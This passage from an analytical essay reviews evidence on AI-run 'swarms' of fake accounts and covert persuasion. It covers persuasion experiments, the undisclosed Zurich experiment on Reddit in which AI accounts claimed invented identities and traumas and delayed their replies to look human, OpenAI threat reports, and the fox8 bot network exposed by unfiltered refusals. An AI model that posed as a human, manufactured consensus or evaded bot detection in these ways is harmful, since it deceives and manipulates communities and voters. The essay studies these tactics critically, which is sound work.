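| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's usual reply ran to 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People would soon doubt a covert account posing as a retired postman if it answered every objection within a second, at the length of a newspaper column. To stay hidden, the account would have to give up the advantage that made the AI better than the best people. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion, which is better than most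 forums are used to, and the company could run hundreds of such accounts.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised. The dam company may therefore find it easier to get the few anglers who already like the idea of a reservoir, but have never written to the county planner, to do so than to change the other anglers' minds.

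### A paid conversation and a passing post

All these participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to do a task that included reading what the model wrote. An angler who opens the forum to check the water level doesn't have to read the other posts.

In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. The conversation was 41% more effective than the message with one model and 52% more effective with another, which implies that the message alone moved people by about seven points. That is a surprisingly large effect for a single text, but these participants had a question about it to answer afterwards. If one forum member in ten read a post that attentively and the rest skipped it, the average effect on everyone who had it in their feed would be 0.7 points.

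Ordinary comments may change minds less than a polished message does. In an experiment described in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people gave their view on a topic, read three messages from peers and gave their view again. The overall distribution of opinions hardly changed, though on average people moved slightly towards more balanced positions. The researchers also gave a language model each participant's profile and the same messages, but it struggled to simulate how the participants' views changed. This is a direct reason for caution about simulations in which a language model reports a citizen's new opinion.

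The survey experiments did not test the constant presence of a swarm. Participants knew the persuader only from a short conversation, so the experiments can't show whether months of acquaintance would add to the effect or whether readers would tire of hearing about the dam.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK who talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide that aim. Some saw a label saying that the chatbot was AI. Others saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. A covert account like the postman never discloses that intent, so studies in which people knew the account would try to persuade them may, in this respect, understate how persuasive it could be.

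### One voice or several

One persuasive account could do all of this without a swarm, and a thousand accounts could do it to a thousand people. A synthetic consensus is supposed to have an additional effect. Testing for that effect requires an experiment that changes the number of voices while keeping the arguments the same.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one issue and the opposite side on the other. When they disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinion towards their side by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. A single agent making the same case moved opinion 0.16 points away from its side. Five agents did not do significantly better than one. Song and colleagues suggest that the larger group felt pushy and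 that some people became more set in their views in response.

Some participants noticed the pressure. One of 31 mentioned it with a single agent, four of 33 with three agents and six of 30 with five. One person described the five agents as "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But participants did not regard the agents' view as better informed when more agents held it, which was sensible because chatbots in the same experiment are hardly independent sources.

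The newcomer to the forum trusts the twenty anglers because she thinks they are independent people, but Song's participants had no reason to think that of the agents. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the discomfort of being outnumbered but little about how people respond to agreement as evidence, which could well be the stronger influence when the fakes pass for people. The sample was also small, and three agents had an advantage over one on only one of the two issues.

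Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, kept the number of agents at three and varied how many disagreed with the participant. In one group, all three opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed the participant and two supported them. In the third, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the two supporters then changed sides one after the other. The 127 participants gave their opinion before the discussion and after each of four rounds of chat.

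On questions of fact, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents were opposed from the start. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. If the same holds on the forum, a false majority would more easily persuade people that the dam won't hurt the trout than that the valley ought to have a dam. When the agents changed sides gradually, participants' confidence rose later and the rise lasted longer, as if they took each convert as new evidence.

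This is hard to read as a measure of social proof, for two reasons. First, three opponents can make more arguments than one, so participants may have faced more arguments as well as more opponents. Second, the clearest differences are in the absolute size of the change, which counts moves away from the agents as much as moves towards them, and some people did move away. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordination and held their original view more firmly. Lee and Lee did not test a swarm that varies its tone to avoid that suspicion.

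The dam campaign also has converts, invented anglers who complain at first and slowly change their minds. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tests a simple form of this tactic. One AI agent argues a case while a second, on the participant's side of the conversation, visibly gives in. In some versions, the participant and the second agent first chat for five turns to build rapport. The paper presents the result as a conformity effect, in which people tend to follow the agent that gives in.

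### A quarter of the group

In the zealot models, a stubborn minority wins because a rule makes the others copy it. Centola, Becker and colleagues replaced those others with real people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and split them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the program paired the members of a group at random and showed both partners a picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own partner's choice and did not know how large the group was, yet every group soon settled on one name.

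The researchers then introduced confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. When confederates made up less than 25% of the group, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. The largest of these unsuccessful minorities was 21%. In all five groups where confederates made up 25% or more, most of the other members adopted the new name. With 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% did. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

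Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a quarter of a group can win over the other three quarters, even though everybody is paid to go along with the majority. In the model, people remember their last dozen or so partners and choose the name that would have matched most of them. If a quarter of partners use the new name, a member meets it three times in twelve on average, too few to make switching worthwhile. But by a binomial calculation, about 1.4% of runs of twelve partners contain seven or more who use the new name, and a member who has just had such a run does better by switching. That member's next partners then meet the new name a little more often, and some of them switch too. With a minority of 15%, such runs are about twenty times rarer, and the few who switch soon switch back.

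The 25% figure has often been repeated outside the paper, usually without the researchers' warning that they do not expect it to be universal. In their model, the threshold depends on how much people remember. Earlier theoretical work had put it at 10% of the population, and studies of women in corporate leadership had put it at 30% or even 40%.

On the forum, a quarter would mean about 667 invented anglers alongside two thousand real ones. That may be too high or too low. In the naming game, everybody has one encounter per round, so a quarter of the members supply a quarter of the encounters. On a forum, three hundred fake members who each post a little over twice as often as a real member would supply a quarter of the posts. Whether this is enough depends on whether readers keep track of posts or people, and the naming game can't distinguish the two.

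A more basic objection is that the players were settling on a convention, not changing a belief. The face has no correct name beyond the one the other players use, so a player who switches from "Anna" to "Emma" gives up nothing she cared about. Someone who thinks the dam will ruin the river has a reason that still holds when seven of the last twelve posts disagree, and unlike the players, she isn't fined for each disagreement. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to established behaviour can add resistance. When they gave the simulated people in their model a bias in favour of the old convention, the threshold rose only slightly, but a mild preference for a familiar name is very different from a political conviction.

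The experiment fits attempts a swarm might make to change a forum's conventions better than it fits the dam vote. These conventions include which words members use for the project, whether it is rude to mention the company's money, and whether a post about politics belongs on a fishing forum. Members do face a small social penalty for breaking them. The researchers mention governments that place hired commenters in online communities to shift the tone of discussion.

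### When some of the group are AI

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used a similar game that included AI agents. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, randomly paired members described the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The agents' instructions were to play the game well, which meant matching their partners, rather than to spread propaganda. At the end, the researchers measured how similar the descriptions in the group had become, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement.

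| Share of AI agents | Agents and people | Agreement in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 and 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 3 and 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 8 and 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 18 and 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents helped the people to agree, apparently because the agents adapted to them. When agents made up a third or half of the group, the people and the agents favoured different descriptions, and the group agreed less. When agents made up three quarters, agreement rose again, but the group now used the agents' kind of description. People in the human-led group described the figure as something like a sitting rabbit, while in the group dominated by agents the shared words were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

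The agents influenced people without arguing. Because the agents share a language model, they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than the people did, and the people drifted towards the descriptions that many of their partners already used. People in the mostly-AI group agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. This is one of the more interesting findings for the theory of synthetic consensus, because it shows people going along with an apparent norm that they don't much like.

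Chen and colleagues cite the Science article on swarms and say that they have measured the conditions under which such steering "becomes possible", which claims more than their results support. They tested only one group at each level, so the dip in the middle of the table could partly reflect which 24 members were in each group. The small p-values don't remove this doubt, because they come from comparing people and descriptions from the same few groups. Agents took over completely only where they outnumbered people by three to one, which would require six thousand fake accounts on the forum.

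In a further run, agents made up a third of the group, and the researchers told them to keep their own wording. The agents gained influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, but the group as a whole agreed less than before. In the naming game, by contrast, a stubborn quarter had been enough to win over nearly everyone. The task may explain the difference, because names either match or don't, while descriptions can partly match.

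After the game, the researchers showed participants some of their earlier exchanges and asked whether the partner had been a person or an AI. People were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description they thought an AI had written. Covert accounts are built to avoid that reaction. But the reluctance faded in the group where most members were agents, though that result comes from six people.

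*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) comes closer to studying opinions. Participants in a network of 25 saw their neighbours' statements and revised their own, without knowing which neighbours were AI. But they were told to write what the people they had observed would probably agree with, so they could write a statement while believing the opposite.

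### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers have come closest to real infiltration on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, even partly, they can award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich replied to these posts through accounts run largely by language models, without telling the community.

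According to the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the program assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier contributions. The third kind came from a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. The program wrote 16 drafts for each reply and chose the best in a knockout tournament judged by a language model. It typically waited about 15 minutes before posting the winner, so that a fast reply would not look suspicious.

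Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, those in the community's own style 9% and human replies 3%. Again, personal information made almost no difference. During the four months, the accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "comment karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, and the team said that no user had voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing.

These figures are weaker evidence of persuasion than they look. The team randomised posts among the three kinds of AI reply but not between AI and human writers, so the comparison with people is less reliable. It replied to 1,061 posts but excluded more than half because they had since been deleted, leaving 478. If posters who were unmoved deleted their posts more often than those who awarded deltas, the remaining sample overstates how persuasive the bots were, though the human figure may have a similar bias.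 Giving a delta also takes little effort, and people go to this community to have their views challenged, which is not why people join an anglers' forum.

The experiment did not test apparent agreement, because its accounts, though run by the same operator, each tried to persuade people separately. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They were spread over 1,515 threads, so a poster hardly ever met two of the accounts in one discussion.

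The content of the comments explains much of the anger. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or a life experience, and 65% appealed to personal experience. The accounts posed as members of ethnic and religious groups and described personal traumas. The Zurich team had written that one of its researchers checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. Either the researchers checked carelessly or they did not consider an invented trauma unethical.

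The team told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. "We think this was wrong," the moderators wrote in a post quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. They rejected the defence that no one had done such a study before. Reddit's chief legal officer called the team's actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The university, which had approved the study beforehand, stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. The team abandoned the study after the backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, and the preprint was taken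 down. The researchers did not give their names in the draft.

Secrecy had a scientific rationale, because people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently. The team gave this as a reason for leaving the laboratory. But the posters had not agreed to be profiled or deceived, and some were discussing painful subjects with what they took to be a fellow sufferer. The scientific benefit that might have weighed against this was largely lost with the paper. Only an eight-page summary, written while the experiment was still running, and an archive of comments remain, and the archive doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment.

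*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder intervention on Reddit and avoided sensitive topics. The researchers gave small symbolic awards to users who had written ordinary posts and comments, using one account that looked like a person and another that was plainly a bot. Among 2,442 users, including a group that received nothing, no version of the award made people more active over the next 12 hours. An award that the bot said it had given by lottery may have made them less active, but the researchers did not correct that result for multiple comparisons. Recipients did write back, more often to the apparent person than to the bot, so awards might still help an operator who wants to make friends on a forum.

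### Months inside a community

The Zurich accounts operated in the setting closest to a swarm's. They spent four months among real people who took them for human, and they built up a reputation. But each account worked alone. The outcome measured was a public award given within a single discussion, and no one asked the posters a month later what they believed.

Chen and colleagues' game is the better model of repeated contact with a crowd, but it covers 40 short rounds about a shape. A mock social media platform falls somewhere between that game and a real community. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) uses data from one such platform, where bots that learned from experience ran influence campaigns on four topics among consenting volunteers. The researchers recruited 225 people, but only 86 became active and 32 took part daily. Volunteers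 seem to engage less with an artificial community than they would with one they had chosen.

None of these experiments put coordinated, covert agents with lasting identities into one community for months and measured members' private beliefs before, during and afterwards. None compared a community that saw arguments under twenty names with another that saw the same arguments equally often under two, with readers in both believing that all the names belonged to real people. That comparison would isolate what a synthetic consensus adds to repetition. It would be hard to run honestly, because researchers would have to warn volunteers that some members might be fake, and the warning could weaken the effect they wanted to measure.

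## What has been seen on real platforms

The people who run real influence operations don't ask for consent, so their campaigns can go further into a community than an ethical experiment could. These campaigns are also harder to learn from, because investigators usually see only part of an operation and rarely know what its audience believed before or afterwards. The cases here start with a campaign run largely by hand and move towards those with more features of a swarm.

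### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, paid staff to pose as Americans on social media. In a 2023 study in Nature Communications, Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with the Russian posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

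This pattern is very different from SimSoM's main runs, in which every user is equally likely to follow a given inauthentic account. The heavily exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, who probably already agreed with much of what they read.

The study can't rule out a small effect, particularly on the most exposed people, because 1% of the 1,500 participants is only fifteen. It also covers only one platform. But Eady and colleagues measured exposure and opinion in the same people, which investigators have not done for any of the later operations described below.

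### AI as a writing tool

A political party can use AI without hiding who is speaking. Germany's far-right AfD built Alternita, a platform that writes provocative posts with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Irish Times' *AI software that generates ‘rage bait’ developed by Germany's far-right AfD* (2026). The investigative outlet Correctiv reported that the party was already using it on the channels of its co-leader, Alice Weidel. Readers know whose posts these are, and even a thousand of them still express one party's view. It would be an influence operation if the AfD published the same posts under the names of a thousand invented citizens.

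OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed reports on covert use. It can read what operators asked ChatGPT to do, and its investigators then search the web for the resulting text. They rate each operation on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from 1 (one platform, with no sign of wider spread) to 6. An operation reaches 4 when mainstream media carry its material. The scale measures how far content spreads but not whether it persuades anyone.

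The table combines three cases from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and a case study in which OpenAI was the target.

| Operation | Main material | Observed audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts against OpenAI, linked to China | False claims about leaked ChatGPT user data | Little or no engagement | 1 |
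| International Burke Institute, run from Russia | Posts and replies promoting a supposed think tank | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | Batches of comments for many accounts | Over 150,000 views for one post | High 3 |
| "No Bell", probably from Russia | Articles by an invented academic | 3,000 followers on one Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
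| "Trolling Stone", run by Russian speakers and a user in Pakistan | Comments and articles defending an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | A few hundred followers per page; articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |

The two operations rated 4 got that rating because they placed articles on news sites, but their social media accounts did poorly. People also did much of the work. The user in Pakistan had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and had to send daily progress updates. The user behind "No Bell" asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. A news site in Ghana published one of the articles with the dashes stripped out and the sentences garbled.

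"Fish Food" describes something close to a natural experiment on follower counts. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the size of the following probably mattered more than the use of AI. The sample is small, and differences in wording or between the accounts could also have affected the views. Even so, the comparison supports the weaker claim from SimSoM, that an inauthentic account's following limits the damage its messages can do, though it doesn't show how an account gets a large following.

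The largest operation in the February report used hundreds of people. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked the model to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The status reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of accounts across more than 300 foreign platforms. The teams also experimented with Chinese AI models on their own computers. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, but fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. That threshold is high, so other posts may have reached some people, but officials reporting to their superiors have little reason to understate their success.

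In October 2025, the same user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the unit apparently went ahead without it. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts within days. None of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

The harassment may have worked better. Operators said they had provoked the Chinese dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. By late November, X had restricted Hui's account, and impostor accounts filled the search results for Hui's name. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction. If they did, the case fits the Science article's argument that a group of fake accounts can silence a critic without changing anyone's opinion, though this operation took a large staff.

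Some operators have also asked AI to automate their accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, whose users requested code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there. The users invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, who encouraged an influencer to criticise the United States. Part of the campaign was about data centres, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) presents it as an attempt to interfere in the American debate about AI. Requests for such code are a step towards a swarm, but OpenAI can see only what people ask its models to write. A script that runs elsewhere may do far more or less than its author intended.

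Bans seem to have a limited effect on determined operators. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that returned after OpenAI exposed it a year earlier. The operation also used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube, so no single AI company could see the whole campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines.

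Anthropic has reported similar misuse of its model Claude. According to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), Russian and Iranian users tried to use Claude to build networks of fake profiles and news sites. In September 2026, the company disabled accounts that had supplied material to Russian state media, including false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu.

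### Invented people and institutions

In July 2024, the US Justice Department said it had disrupted a Russia-linked bot farm with 968 X accounts posing as Americans. Marcus and colleagues cite the case as proof that the threat is "not hypothetical". Investigators seized two internet domains that the operators had used for the accounts' email addresses. These domains linked the accounts regardless of what each one posted. The accounts had separate identities but one operator and software behind them, so they reach at least the second level, coordinated personas, of the ladder that Walulya and colleagues proposed. Nobody published a measurement of how many Americans followed the accounts or changed their minds because of them.

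An operator can also invent an authority instead of a crowd. The International Burke Institute claimed to be an expert community in Israel, with Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One credited a study of migration policy to an Australian food scientist. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who hadn't known the site was using her name. It also found that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank.

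ChatGPT wrote social media posts that promoted the institute but not the articles on its site. The dam company's equivalent would be an "Institute for River Health" for its fake anglers to cite. Such an institute needs only a few convincing pages and is useful because people quote it without checking.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns of this kind. One involved a Russian-run research centre that nominally studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre's local employees apparently worked in good faith and wrote much of its research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as faking leaked documents. The campaign was nearly the reverse of a swarm, because real people made a fake organisation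 credible.

The other campaign came from Iran and used seven invented Western journalists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports nearly 100 articles, and Drozdiak reports that a dozen online outlets published the campaign's work. The operators also generated social media comments in bulk.

OpenAI rated one of the two campaigns 4 and the other 5. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, calls them the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI has reported. But two operations had already scored a low 4 in February, so only the rating of 5 is clearly new.

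Some evidence suggests that AI can expand this kind of output without making it less believable. Walulya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wack and colleagues of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it began to use AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility, but this doesn't show that the campaign changed political views.

In July 2026, CeMAS, a German non-profit that studies disinformation and extremism, identified 47 German-language YouTube channels on which AI-generated presenters discussed politics. Frühwirth (2026) analysed 38 of them, with more than 1,800 videos, in *This Expert Does Not Exist*. Most covered geopolitics, especially the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and some covered German domestic politics. The channels had similar designs and content, and their registration dates and active periods partly overlapped, which suggested coordination.

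Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos* (2026) reports more than 7.5 million views in total, or about 4,000 per video if that figure covers the 1,800 videos. User interactions suggested that some viewers were real people, and the channels stayed online for months. The motive is unclear. Similar channels elsewhere have been used both to make money and to push a political line, so it would be premature to call this an influence operation. One person with a template and a publishing schedule could also have produced the known evidence of coordination, which doesn't show that the presenters adapted to their audience or had any autonomy.

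### The 2026 midterm elections

Before the American midterms of 3 November 2026, Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of AI-made clips on X so that the clips looked popular. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation into the clips, which showed actors and musicians, including Robert De Niro and Cher, attacking Democrats. This tactic is closer to flooding in SimSoM than to infiltration, and it doesn't require bots to gain followers or hold conversations.

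Gordon (2026) reports in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* that the investigation attributed the accounts to an operation called Matryoshka. An analyst Gordon interviewed instead emphasised the role of Storm-1516, another Russian group known for fake videos. It was not obvious from the clips who had made them.

The most widely seen fake may have been a video that appeared on 20 October and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. That figure is somewhat doubtful, because view counters count views rather than people, and Russian operators were inflating view counts on X that autumn. The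 network-analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, which had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation, according to the monitoring company NewsGuard. There was little reliable reporting on the claim yet, so the chatbots had mainly the false version to draw on. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may not have planned this.

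The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to do it deliberately. Its many websites republish large amounts of pro-Kremlin material, apparently more for software than for human readers. The network is highly automated but, unlike a swarm, has no personas that talk to people. A test by the laboratory CASM Technology suggests that the general approach can work. Drozdiak reports that chatbots in the test cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six. She doesn't name the group, so the figure may not apply to the Pravda network. How often chatbots repeat a falsehood also depends heavily on which questions the testers choose.

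People familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia was the most active foreign power and was trying to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. China focused on particular races, and Iran on trust in the electoral system. The sources knew of no attempt to interfere with voting infrastructure. Drozdiak adds that any effect on the vote would be hard to determine, partly because a campaign may aim to shift opinion on Ukraine rather than on one candidate. All these reports appeared before election day, so they describe attempts and audiences but not results.

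### fox8

The best-documented network of AI-written accounts that held conversations dates from 2023. Around the middle of that year, Menczer and his colleagues searched Twitter for bots that posted AI-generated text. In the article that Stuff reprinted, he says they found a network of more than a thousand bots that promoted cryptocurrency scams. The researchers called it fox8 after one of the fake news sites that the bots amplified.

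The researchers found the bots through ChatGPT refusals that careless programmers had failed to filter out. The bots took their text from ChatGPT, and when a request broke OpenAI's rules, the software posted the refusal as a normal tweet. The most common refusal began, "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with this request", which a real person has little reason to post.

The fox8 bots replied to and retweeted one another and real users in believable exchanges. According to Menczer, this led the platform's recommendation system to show their posts more widely, and they gained significant numbers of followers. He does not say how many of these followers were real people, a figure needed to compare fox8 with SimSoM's infiltration parameter.

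Menczer's own detection tool, Botometer, could not tell the bots from humans. Such tools are trained on accounts that people have labelled as bot or human. Older bots often repeated themselves and rarely held a conversation, so a tool trained on them would have been unlikely to flag accounts that wrote varied replies. Software for detecting AI-written text also failed, perhaps because tweets are so short.

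Menczer believes that fox8 was "only the tip of the iceberg", since better programmers would filter out the refusals or use models that don't refuse. A rough calculation shows how much difference a filter makes. If a fraction p of a bot's posts are refusals, the chance that at least one appears in n posts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in every thousand posts is a refusal, a bot that posts 500 times has a 39% chance of giving itself away. A filter that catches 99% of the refusals reduces that chance to 0.5%. In a network of a thousand bots, about five would still post a refusal, but researchers would have to recognise those five as part of a network. The method therefore finds only careless operators and can't show how many careful ones there are.

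On the ladder, fox8 falls somewhere between coordinated personas and an adaptive campaign. Its accounts acted together and answered people automatically, but there is no evidence that they changed tactics when something failed, or that they pursued anything beyond the scam. Nobody measured how much money people lost or whether the fake conversations changed anyone's view of cryptocurrency.

### Reports of greater autonomy

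The strongest claim to have found a swarm is still the New York Times report of September 2026 on thousands of autonomous bots. If the bots chose their own messages and targets, they would reach the third level of the ladder, an adaptive campaign. But "autonomous" can also mean only that the bots posted without a person triggering each post, as crude bots did in the 2010s.

*Gekaufte Mehrheit* (Deilmann, 2026), an article for the German campaign group Campact, describes an AI-generated Iranian network whose fake American accounts gained 80,000 real followers in six months. This would be the most direct evidence so far that such accounts can infiltrate a real audience. But Deilmann gives no source for the number and does not say how many accounts shared the followers. The article also calls the Alan Turing Institute "US-American", though it is British, when crediting it with a finding about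 campaigns run from start to finish by AI agents. The article's details therefore need checking against the original research.

Other evidence concerns what companies offer. Marcus and colleagues cite leaked documents about GoLaxy that describe a system for collecting data, profiling people and running AI personas. They also mention Doublespeed, a venture-funded company that advertises controlling thousands of social media accounts through physical devices so that the activity looks human. These documents and advertisements show that somebody wants to build or sell such systems, but a sales pitch is weak evidence that a product works and weaker evidence that a buyer has used it on a community.

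A rumour in October 2026 shows how little evidence people sometimes accept. After Ukraine attacked data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, the data expert Marijn Markus noticed that some accounts had gone "suddenly terribly quiet". Many of them posed as Trump supporters or critics of the European Union. Other observers saw less applause for known troll accounts. News outlets and social media users speculated that the attack had knocked out Russia's propaganda bots.

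Deilmann points out that nobody had shown the connection with numbers, and that many of the networks that spread Kremlin propaganda operate outside Russia. Accounts also fall silent all the time. If one in ten went quiet in an ordinary week, somebody watching 500 suspicious accounts would see about 50 fall silent in the week after any event, but would be more likely to remember the week of the explosion.

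A proper test would start with a list of suspected accounts drawn up before the attack. Researchers would compare their hourly posts with those of ordinary accounts and of suspected networks based elsewhere, then check whether the accounts that went silent resumed posting when the data centres came back online. Without this comparison, the rumour is not evidence that the accounts were bots, let alone that they ran on Yandex's computers.

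### Are swarms already in use?

Menczer wrote in February 2026 that the threat is "no longer theoretical" and that his group's evidence suggests "these tactics are already being deployed". In October, Walulya and colleagues, in a team led by Schroeder, found "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale. Menczer and Schroeder both helped write the Science article, so they share a definition and many of the same concerns.

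The two statements differ mostly in what they cover. Menczer writes about tactics, so fake accounts that chat with people, boost each other and collect followers are enough to support the claim. fox8 did all of this with more than a thousand accounts. The October statement is about a complete system that is fully autonomous and operates at scale. fox8 could therefore support Menczer's claim without contradicting the October statement.

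The October statement also doesn't rule out swarms that are only partly autonomous. The paper's definition requires only "some degree of operational autonomy", so an operation that a person checks once a week could count as a swarm. The paper is less definite about whether such operations exist. Schroeder had made a stronger claim in January, when he, Marcus and Kunst wrote of swarms "now emerging".

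Applying the definition requires deciding whether the accounts in a given case adapted to their audience, and the public evidence is seldom enough to decide that. Suppose the invented anglers stop talking about jobs and start talking about flood safety. Their software may have switched topics because flood safety gets more replies, or an employee may have read the forum and changed the instructions. The posts would look the same either way. The operator's instructions or the platform's records could show which happened, but outsiders normally have neither.

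The cases described here support Menczer's claim well for the individual tactics and for moderately sophisticated networks. The case reported by the New York Times is the main candidate for an adaptive swarm with a political aim. The October paper correctly states that nobody has clearly documented a fully autonomous swarm.

### What researchers can no longer see

Menczer's group carried out the fox8 search shortly before X ended free data access for academics. Researchers who wanted to repeat it across the platform would now have to pay or get special permission, and bot operators have had three years to learn from the mistake that exposed fox8. Schroeder told SINTEF that the major platforms have all closed the interfaces researchers used to collect data. "We no longer have the ability to analyse the content", he said.

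The US government has also cut back its own investigations. Drozdiak reports that the Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt once directed, arguing that such programmes curtailed free speech. Menczer says the administration has defunded academic research on these campaigns too.

AI companies partly fill the gap, but their sample is skewed because they catch only people who use their models. An operator can avoid them by running an open model on a private computer, as the Chinese teams apparently did for some of their work. The most autonomous swarms may be the least likely to appear in a threat report, because an operator who plans to run thousands of agents for months has good reason not to depend on a company that can read the instructions and close the account.

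This weakens the October finding in a way that a short calculation can show. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that a swarm is operating, and d the chance that researchers would find it if it were. If they find nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 50% before the search. With good access to data and an 80% chance of detection, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 17%. With a 10% chance of detection, it falls only to 47%. The lack of clear evidence in 2026 is much closer to the second case, so it offers little reassurance.

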